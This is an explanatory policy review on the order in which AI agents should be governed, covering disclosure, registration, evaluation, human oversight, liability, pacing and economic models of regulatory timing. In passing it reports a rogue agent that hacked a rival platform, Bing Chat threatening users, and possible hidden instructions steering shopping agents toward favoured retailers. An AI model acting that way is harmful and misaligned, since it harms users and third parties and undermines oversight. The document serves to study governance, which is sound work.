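# What governance should come first for AI agents: the order of testing, oversight, liability and regulation

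## AI agents and the tools for governing them

An AI agent is a computer program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Agents spread into consumer products and offices during 2025 and 2026, and governments are still working out how to control them. They can make companies disclose, register or test what they build. They can also send in auditors, insist on a human supervisor, assign liability for harm, require licences, or slow the development of more capable models. No government has the staff or the knowledge to do all of this at once, and some of these measures do not work until another is in place, so people disagree about which should come first.

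### What an agent is

A traveller who wants a weekend in Lisbon for under £400 can ask a chatbot to suggest dates, airlines and a hotel. The traveller then opens the websites, checks the prices and types in a card number, with several chances to notice a mistake. An agent with a browser and the card can take the same request, search the sites, find that the cheap flight has sold out, and buy a ticket for a later one before the traveller knows about the change.

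Unlike earlier automation, an AI agent chooses its own steps. An ordinary booking script also runs unattended, but a programmer wrote its steps beforehand and can read them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, separate "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the user hands to the agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same idea in engineering terms, with a language model determining the actions, their order and their number while the task is running.

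The literature review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) found no generally accepted definition of agentic AI. The working definition it quotes from Singapore's government describes systems that plan across multiple steps "using AI agents", which leaves "agent" undefined. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set criteria for inclusion instead. A product had to work with minimal oversight (they required a middling degree of autonomy), break a broad goal into smaller ones, change things in its surroundings, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, it had to be able to use tools at least three times without step-by-step guidance and to write to a computer as well as read from it, which the travel agent does easily.

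According to the same survey, regulators care about the distinction because an agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot mostly does harm through a person who acts on what it wrote.

Four parties have a stake in the Lisbon booking. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts the agent to work for itself or its customers. In this case, it might be a travel company that has adapted a developer's model. The user is the traveller. Third parties, such as the hotel or the airline, are affected without having had a say. One company can be both developer and deployer. EU law calls the developer a "provider" and a business that uses an AI system a "deployer".

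### Agents at the end of 2026

In April 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) described agents that shop and book through a browser as unreliable, though improving. They are now a mass-market product. OpenAI's Dots browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. They cost $100 a month until 2 December 2026, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct do similar work. When Dots launched in September, Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each one has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user has closed the chat. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

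Figures on use at work are rougher, because surveys tend to ask about AI in general. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026). A fifth said that AI now handles at least one task they or their team used to pass to a coworker or contractor. AI seldom did a whole task, though. Even in software design, where this was most common, only 10% of the people who do such work said AI did all or nearly all of it.

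The most detailed evidence on how people and agents divide work comes from coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Each instruction led the agent to take around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

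### The tools

**Disclosure and registration** let outsiders see who built an agent, which model they built it on, and how they tested it. Disclosure means publishing these facts or giving them to an authority, and registration means entering them in an official list. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to register them in an EU database before selling them (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

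**Incident reporting** is a duty or practice of telling an authority or the public when an agent causes harm or nearly does. For example, someone would have to report it if the travel agent bought forty tickets to Lisbon. The AI Act requires such reports for serious incidents, but only where a causal link to the AI has been established. That link can be hard to show when the fault could lie in the model, a booking tool or the settings.

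**Evaluation** tests what an agent can do or tends to do under set conditions. It can measure capability, such as whether the agent can navigate an unfamiliar airline website, or tendency, such as whether it overspends when a website offers an upgrade. For 25 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, the company had published no results from its own safety tests.

In an **audit**, someone other than the team responsible checks whether safety claims are true and whether the company is following the rules. The auditor may repeat the company's evaluations, read its records or question its staff. The survey found no information about outside testing for 23 of the 30 agents.

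**Human oversight** lets a person watch an agent, approve its actions or stop it. For example, the traveller must confirm each payment. The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including with a stop button or something similar. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly require the businesses using those systems to implement the oversight measures.

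**Liability** makes someone pay for harm. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. The prospect of paying is also supposed to make companies careful in advance.

A **licence** is official permission that a company must have before it develops, releases or uses an agent or model. The AI Act mostly does not require one. Providers generally assess their own compliance before putting their systems on the market.

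**Pacing** limits how fast companies develop or release more capable models, for instance by imposing a waiting period between generations. It applies to frontier models, the most capable at a given time, so it would affect the travel agent only through the model the agent runs on.

Lawyers sort tools like these by whether they operate before harm occurs (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Registration, evaluation, licences and pacing belong mainly to the first group and liability to the second. The others are harder to classify. An audit can take place before release or a year later. Human approval comes before an agent makes a payment but long after the product went on sale, and an incident report follows one accident to help prevent another. A bill can also combine both types. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes the AI AGENT Act, a 2026 proposal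 by the US senator Mark Warner, under which a consumer's agent could act only within a documented permission that the user can revoke, and would have to keep records of its actions. The permission requirement applies before any harm occurs, while the records are mostly useful afterwards.

To write an ex ante rule, a regulator has to anticipate what could go wrong. Ex post tools don't require this, but someone has to trace the harm to a cause and find a party able to pay.

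### Three meanings of "first"

People who want to put one tool first can mean different things by "first". Some mean earliest in time, because the tool is quick or the danger is close. Others mean that another tool depends on it. For example, an auditor cannot check an agent against a standard that nobody has written. "First" can also mean that a tool gets priority for scarce staff and political attention, even if it takes years to finish.

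The AI Act shows that a governance measure adopted first can depend on one that comes later. The law entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems relied on technical standards to spell out what terms such as "accuracy" require, and the standards bodies ran late. Gardhouse and colleagues, who expected the standards in the last quarter of 2026, call the delay a key factor in the postponement of those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

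A third answer is to put staffing first. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, had 125 employees in late 2025, in six units with different jobs. It offered senior technical staff base pay of $52,000 to $109,000, while the UK's AI Security Institute was paying $126,000 to $175,000 and METR, which specialises in evaluating agents, up to $340,000. Better standards would not have closed that pay gap. If a shortage of skilled people is the main constraint, hiring them should be funded first, whatever the legislative timetable.

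### What agents change for regulators

Regulators have long dealt with complicated products and unpredictable employees, but AI agents are harder to govern in part because they act so fast. An agent can search, choose and pay in less time than its user needs to read the confirmation email. The Regulatory Review describes agents' speed and scale as outpacing conventional oversight. Reed and colleagues go further and argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective at managing risk. That seems right for preventing harm, but it applies less to compensation, since a court can still award damages years later.

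Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's oversight rules assume a person can follow an agent's actions as they happen and can halt or reverse them. Some actions, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, can't be reversed. An agent can be made to stop and ask first, but each pause makes it less useful, and people who approve a long run of sensible requests may begin to approve them without checking. Products differ considerably in how much control they give users. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that some agents sought approval only for steps such as logins and payments. Two of the five browser agents they examined gave the user no way to intervene once a task had begun.

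Responsibility is also harder to assign. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not what a travel company will do with it. The travel company knows its customers but may have little technical skill, and the traveller knows only what the trip is for. Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody in the chain has a complete picture, so a regulator that places every duty on one party will hold it responsible for things it can't see or control. They would keep the regulated business primarily responsible and give the companies behind it duties that match what they know and can prevent. The law leaves out some parties altogether. The AI Act treats the makers of third-party tools, such as the booking software an agent uses, as neither model providers nor system providers. Users also can't see some of the arrangements between companies. For example, a developer could give a shopping agent hidden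 instructions to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer.

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argues that this calls for targeted refinements rather than new law, since courts already handle similar problems of causation in medical malpractice cases. His argument concerns who pays after an injury, but a regulator trying to prevent one still has to decide which company to inspect.

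Governing agents also requires deciding what to inspect. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its tools and permissions, and where it is working. With read-only access to airline websites, the travel agent can do little harm beyond wasting the user's time. If it also has a payment card and access to the user's work email, the risks are quite different, even though the model is the same. The AI Act, by contrast, sorts systems largely by their intended use, and models largely by the computing power used to train them.

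An AI agent that does well in one setting can fail in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, and one anecdote is little evidence of how often such failures happen. Still, a test in Anthropic's offices would have poorly predicted how the system performed at the *Journal*. Failures can also be much more serious. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in which OpenAI said that a rogue agent had hacked a rival platform.

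*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* emphasises that, even within a single task, the meaning of a step depends on the steps before it. Opening a scan of the traveller's passport is routine, and so is sending an email. But emailing a stranger just after opening the passport may not be, and a reviewer who approves actions one at a time could miss the connection.

All this weakens any tool that examines an agent only once. A company's pre-launch report can be accurate when filed and still omit the most consequential things the agent later does. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore want regulators to keep monitoring how agents behave in use. That takes technical infrastructure and expert staff, so a government that agreed would have to start hiring well before the infrastructure was ready.

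## Intervening early or late

A government that regulates agents early has to decide before it has seen much of what they do in ordinary use. This is one side of Collingridge's dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to say what needs changing. But "by the time these consequences are apparent", he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling, 2018).

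Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design or use, but they could not foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are easy to see, but the car is hard to change because so many other technologies depend on it. An AI agent becomes similarly hard to change when a travel company rebuilds its booking process around one and lets go of the staff who used to make the bookings.

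Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could spot quickly and undo easily, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not expect to help. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers have tended to neglect his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few large ones. The travel company could follow this advice by making sure it can switch to another developer's model, or by keeping a few staff who can still book a flight.

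Making correction easy costs money, though. Croy objects that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some idea of how often things will go wrong, and how badly. Collingridge had ruled out that forecast. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could predict the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car.

The record since 1980 supports Croy on this point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. Governments have done well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. For example, they let millions of polluting cars onto the road and then cleaned them up, which works only if the damage is neither sudden nor permanent. They have also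 done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where competent operators build in several layers of backup. They have struggled with new causes of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

The right time to act may differ from one harm to the next. Unauthorised payments and leaked passports are old problems, and a regulator can write rules about them now. But nobody has much experience of what happens when thousands of agents deal mainly with one another.

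### Option value

Economists approach the same choice through option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Option value can favour waiting, because a government that imposes a costly rule cannot get the money back if the danger turns out to be small, but it can also favour acting early, because some damage is permanent and a government that waits loses the chance to prevent it. The idea goes back to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry.

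Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy to end a source of pollution costs $2 billion, which society cannot recover. The damage it prevents is worth $2.5 billion on average, so by an ordinary cost-benefit test, society should adopt it at once. But in ten years, society will learn whether each ton of pollution does 50% less or 50% more damage than expected. If the damage is low, the policy will not have been worth its cost. Pindyck calculates that, with the value of this information included, waiting is worth $87 million more than adopting the policy now.

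He then halves the pollutant's decay rate, so that whatever accumulates during the wait lasts longer. With the cost of the policy and the uncertainty about damage per ton unchanged, acting at once is now worth $162 million more than waiting.

Greater uncertainty can favour waiting over early action. When Pindyck widens the range of possible damage but keeps the average the same, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, because there is more to regret if the policy proves needless. That result depends on damage rising in proportion to pollution. In a later survey, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) considers tipping points, where damage turns catastrophic at some unknown level. These favour earlier and stronger action, though he says it is unclear by how much.

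For agents, the permanent damage might be a stolen identity, or a dangerous model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) someone has published for anyone to download. Regulation can also cause losses that a government cannot recover, including useful products that never reached the market and money spent on compliance systems. Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* lists political inflexibility, alongside sunk costs, as a reason policy is hard to reverse, and notes that this effect is often larger than that of irreversible environmental damage. By that reasoning, adopting a rule early is easier to justify if it has an expiry date.

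### A pilot or a full release

To see how these considerations combine, suppose a new agent yields benefits worth 10 a year and becomes obsolete after two years. Nobody can tell in advance whether it is dangerous, but with probability *p* it is, and then it also does harm worth 100 a year at full scale.

If the developer releases the agent to everyone and the regulator steps in only after harm occurs, the first year is worth 10 − 100*p* on average. If the agent is dangerous, the harm has made this clear by the second year and the regulator withdraws it, so that year is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average. The total is 20 − 110*p*.

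Alternatively, the developer can run a pilot at one tenth of the scale for the first year. Benefits and harms both fall to a tenth, so the pilot year is worth 1 − 10*p*. If the pilot shows whether the agent is safe, the developer fully releases only a safe agent, and the second year is again worth 10(1 − *p*), for a total of 11 − 20*p*. Compared with full release in the first year, the pilot gives up benefits worth 9 but avoids expected harm of 90*p*, so it is the better choice when *p* exceeds 0.1.

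Real pilots miss some dangerous agents, so suppose this one detects a dangerous agent with probability *q*. Each one it misses brings 10 in benefits and 100 in harm during the second year, which reduces the pilot's value by 90*p*(1 − *q*).

| Chance that the agent is dangerous (*p*) | Full release | Pilot that always detects danger | Pilot that detects danger half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 10 | 7.75 |
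| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 7 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −35 | 1 | −21.5 |

At *p* = 0.2, a pilot that catches half of the dangerous agents is no better than full release, and both are worse than a ban, which is worth zero. An agent that passes such a pilot still has an 11% chance of being dangerous. A year of full use does more expected harm than good when that chance is above 10%, so the regulator would be wrong to treat the pass as permission. To be better than a ban at *p* = 0.2, the pilot has to catch at least 61% of dangerous agents.

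The example also assumes that the regulator can withdraw the agent promptly. If it cannot, because customers depend on the agent or the legal process takes another year, full release is worth only 20 − 200*p*. A reliable pilot is then the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 0.05, half the earlier threshold. Slow regulators therefore have more reason to insist on pilots than quick ones.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

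So far, people have learned about the danger only by using the agent. If a year of laboratory research could show whether the agent is dangerous without releasing it, waiting would be worth 10(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.2 that is 8, compared with 7 for a perfect pilot. Economists who have studied the timing of AI regulation disagree largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

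In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) suppose that society learns about a technology's risks over time. The best path is then to adopt it slowly at first and speed up later. If the harm grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. A single rule for every sector helps but generally falls short of the best outcome, which suggests separate limits for, say, agents that book travel and agents that work in hospitals.

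*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that regulators learn from real use. In that case, faster adoption generally reveals problems sooner, and the argument for it is stronger if society can reverse it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a firm decides in each period how far to scale it up but can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what the firm wants, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

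That rule is an adaptive speed limit. It caps how far the firm may scale the technology in each period, and the regulator resets the cap as information comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The firm may choose any scale up to the cap.

The proof starts with a firm that has no private information. No rule for such a firm can do better than the path the regulator would choose, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that path. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that the speed limit always delivers at least this much. Under the limit, the firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. A firm more willing than society to take risks will do that only if it has learned something worrying or sees value in waiting for news, and in either case society has at least as much reason to be cautious.

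Among the rules with the best worst-case result, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, whatever happened in the meantime. It therefore does not depend on a promise that a future government might break.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limit, who should decide and how to enforce the decision. In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. The next month OpenAI reported that a rogue agent had hacked a rival platform. One incident does not prove the letter right, but it shows that such judgments can quickly become outdated.

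### When safety research should come first

Time is worth more if researchers use it to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how productive that research would have to be. He takes two promises from recent proposals to slow frontier AI. One is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, by which he means an irreversible loss of human control. The other is a deadline that keeps any delay too short for a rival to take the lead.

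In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the risk from every later model. The numbers are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. Gan assumes that at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Many people would put that chance much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. He finds that a lower figure doesn't change his thresholds for research productivity, provided the ceiling is lowered in proportion.

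Without any safety research, the final AI model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. If the developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus a year of delay. No rule can therefore keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30).

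One policy comes fairly close to this minimum. The developer spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and put the rest into more safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

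Gan also argues that pausing for another month is worthwhile if the knowledge gained, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of living with the current model for that month. At the start, the current model is fairly safe and nearly all of the danger lies ahead, so pausing is most valuable early on. At the usual level of safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile just before month 16.

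A later pause can reduce the chance of catastrophe more than an immediate one if stronger AI models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. When Gan assumes that research productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge fades, the best start for a year-long pause moves to month 9.2. That pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 44.8 points from pausing immediately. Neither pause keeps the monthly risk under the scenario's ceiling.

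If safety research produces nothing, a steady limit on capability research can do harm because it leaves people living longer with each dangerous model. In one of Gan's cases, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. People who want to slow capability research therefore have to show that safety researchers can use the extra time.

### Racing

A developer may know that safety research is worthwhile and still skip it because a competitor skips it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. Developers who follow safety procedures spend resources on them and move at normal speed. Those who ignore the procedures move *s* times as fast but face a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers imitate whoever is doing better.

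When the prize is large and close, the result depends on how *r* compares with the gain in speed:

- If *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, cutting corners is better even for the developers as a group.
- If *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), the risk is enough to make developers behave safely without a regulator.
- In between, they would all be better off being careful, but competition pushes them to cut corners.

Regulation helps only in that middle range. If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the range is a 33% to 78% risk of a setback. When the prize is far off, careful developers tend to do better, and in some conditions society benefits from encouraging more risk.

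Han and colleagues were right that a rule can be useless or harmful if the regulator misjudges the race. But they measure welfare by the average payoff to the racers, and in their model the racers also bear the setback. An agent that empties a stranger's bank account harms someone outside the race. Counting harm to such people would widen the range of cases in which regulation helps.

### How well the assumptions fit agents

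Some agents are much easier to withdraw than others. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale a technology back, which is a good description of published model weights but a poor one of OpenAI's Dots, because OpenAI runs them in its own cloud and could switch them off. The argument for learning through use is stronger for a hosted agent like this, at least while its users can still manage without it. However, switching the agent off would not undo actions it has already taken, such as buying a ticket.

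These papers mostly leave out competition between countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo model one regulator and one firm, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask what is best for a single society. Gan's scenario represents the rival only as a fixed 12 months of permitted delay, so the rival does not respond to what the leader does. Han and colleagues model competitors, but not separate governments that might each hope the other will regulate first. So none of these papers shows whether a speed limit would still be best if one country adopted it and another did not. A government that expects to lose its lead has a reason to act later or to seek an agreement first, and these results do not account for that.

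The regulator also has to know a great deal. Han and colleagues require it to know how long the race will last and how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners. Gan's ceiling requires outside assessors to measure the monthly chance of catastrophe, and he acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces that chance. Regulators would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Koh and Sanguanmoo require less, since their regulator can know less than the firm. But it sets the cap using its own information, so a poorly informed regulator may hold back a useful technology or let a dangerous one through. A government therefore has a reason to hire technical staff early, even if it plans to regulate late.

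These analyses also leave out the time it takes to make law. The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model resets its cap every period. Real lawmaking is slower, as the AI Act's postponed duties show, and several generations of agents may be released and replaced before a rule takes effect.

### Acting early without locking in mistakes

Some scholars argue for early action without trying to calculate the best moment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) draws on the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as financial markets and power grids. In these systems, a small fault can spread and cause disproportionate damage. AI agents connect to other software and often share a few underlying models, so a weakness in one model can appear in thousands of products at once.

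Kolt and colleagues compare the timing of intervention to closing borders in a pandemic. Closures work best at the start, when officials know least about the disease. By the time they understand it well, it may have spread too far for closures to help. The case for strong measures can therefore weaken as evidence accumulates. They add that intervention has to reach very large numbers of systems, which may mean relying on automated oversight despite its flaws.

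The comparison to a pandemic is helpful, but it makes the case for early regulation look stronger than it is. Health officials facing a new virus generally know how infections spread and which measures slow them down. They can also lift a lockdown within days. AI regulators know less about how harm will spread, and their rules tend to stay in force much longer.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, draws a more sceptical lesson from the same body of theory. Paz argues that if a law puts systems into fixed risk categories, companies will design products to fall outside the strict ones, and harm will move to areas with less scrutiny. If a rule covered any agent that both chooses and pays for a product, for example, a company could split its travel agent into a search tool and a separate payment tool, and the traveller would be no safer. The argument is largely theoretical and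 does not establish how often this happens, but it is a good reason to check whether a rule has reduced harm, not just whether companies have complied.

Early rules differ in how easily they can be changed. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Act will be difficult to amend, although it lets officials update certain provisions. The EU adopted it before agents became common, and its categories fit them awkwardly. In the United States, by contrast, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting requirements on companies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Fifteen months is little time to learn whether a rule works, and companies that expect a rule to disappear have less reason to invest in following it.

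Paz agrees with Kolt and colleagues that governments should expect to revise rules as they learn. People still disagree about how much evidence should justify a rule. Kolt and colleagues suggest open-ended standards, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. A law might require "adequate" human control of an agent and leave regulators to update what that means. But that work can take a long time, as the AI Act's late standards show.

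## Starting with disclosure, registration and incident reports

A regulator that plans to revise its rules has to learn how agents behave, and the companies that build them hold most of that knowledge. The first rules could therefore require companies to share it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that demands strong evidence before passing any rule may never get that evidence, because some of the postponed rules would have produced it.

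Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but Casper and colleagues think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

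### Why the existing evidence is incomplete

Casper and colleagues distrust the evidence regulators already have, partly because companies choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an early browsing assistant, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the incident. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a good record can mislead people when failures are rare but severe. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster.

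Industries have also used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which.

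The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is, and it includes only cases in which the warnings proved right. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. The analogy is weaker for AI agents because nobody has yet collected evidence on many of the harms people fear from them, and that gap is a further reason to collect it.

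Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for doing so. They include a government institute to study AI risks, a register of frontier models, risk assessments by developers and by outsiders, reports on how people use a model after its release, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt incident reports. Nine of the 15 only require developers to write something down. Two others would let authorities see those documents in full and the public see redacted versions, and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues judged that nine of the 15 goals were fully in place in the EU in February 2025, and one in the United States.

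Companies have a reason not to write dangers down unless the law requires them to assess risks. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later count against the company in a lawsuit. If the law required a risk assessment, a developer that had avoided looking for problems would have no assessment to show the court.

### The case for waiting

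The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the opposing view in *Rules for Robots*. It wants governments to show that a problem exists before they consider solutions. The problem should be substantial and typically systemic, so a few isolated examples would not be enough. Regulators should also look for the root cause, because otherwise they will address only its effects. The venture capitalist Martin Casado, quoted by Casper and colleagues, would keep existing rules until people understand AI's "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

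The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed public reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance burdens.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's test makes sense for a ban or a licence. Applied to disclosure, it is circular, because showing that a problem is systemic takes information about many agents, which outsiders don't have without disclosure. The point about root causes is still useful for deciding what to ask for. A report that a travel-booking agent overspent is of little help unless it also describes the model, the booking tool and the settings. Casper and colleagues call the extra paperwork from registering a model practically negligible, which is believable for a frontier developer but less so for a travel company with five engineers.

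The two sides have moved closer on disclosure. Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article, led by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, for asking that serious regulation meet a high standard of evidence. Bommasani then became a lead writer of a report that California's governor had requested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "evidence-generating" policy and counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should follow.

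Bommasani and colleagues describe their approach as "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their systems and outsiders check it. They also want a system for reporting what goes wrong in use, because even well-designed policies will miss some harms. Existing regulators could handle some of these problems without new powers. For example, a consumer-protection agency could pursue a travel company whose AI agent keeps buying insurance that customers didn't ask for.

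### Published safety documents

Their recommendations shaped SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, according to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it. The think tank Brookings says the law requires developers to publish a safety framework on areas such as internal governance, cybersecurity and incident response, and to review it every year. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, with the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks of this kind.

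Anyone can read these documents, so researchers can compare developers and customers can choose between them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the law. But the duties apply only to developers of frontier models, so a travel company that builds an agent on someone else's model does not have to publish these documents.

The 2025 AI Agent Index shows how much companies voluntarily disclose about their agents. Staufer and colleagues used chatbots with search tools to find 95 candidates, then screened them. A product had to work with little supervision, be open to the public, be usable without engineering skills and suit general tasks. It also needed either wide public interest (at least 10,000 searches, for example) or a prominent developer, such as a company worth $1 billion or more. Thirty products qualified: 12 chat assistants, five browser agents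 and 13 systems for automating office work.

Seven researchers then recorded 45 items of information about each product, including its price, its tools, how users can stop it and what safety tests its developer had run. They relied on public documents and did not test the agents themselves. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

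Staufer and colleagues found no information for 17% of all entries and 56% of the entries on safety. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than of the model it ran on. Nine had capability test scores, and five had results from the company's own safety tests. A company with a blank entry may have done testing and kept the results private, but customers can't use private results to choose between agents.

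*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the index, was published a year earlier and covered 67 agents. Fewer than 20% of their developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations, according to AI Frontiers. In the later index, half of the 30 agents had a safety framework and three had documented outside testing. Some of the apparent progress on policies is probably due to how agents were selected, since the first index included more academic projects and the second favoured large companies.

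Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient. AI Frontiers suggested that governments start by keeping their own index. That would be fairly cheap, judging by the size of the research team, and a government could require companies to supply missing information.

### Registering models and agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes two registers, one for frontier models and one for agents. The first would help governments understand what companies are building. Each developer would tell a national agency how much computing power and data it used to train a model, where the data came from, what tests it ran and what risks it knows of. The model would not have to pass any test, and the agency would keep the information confidential. Its staff could compare filings and notice, for instance, that one developer had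 found a dangerous capability that others had not tested for.

Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new hire has the right to work. If the agency suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model, so Hadfield describes the register as a possible "off-switch". The off-switch would require software that checks a model's status continuously, perhaps every time someone uses it. Suspension would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong.

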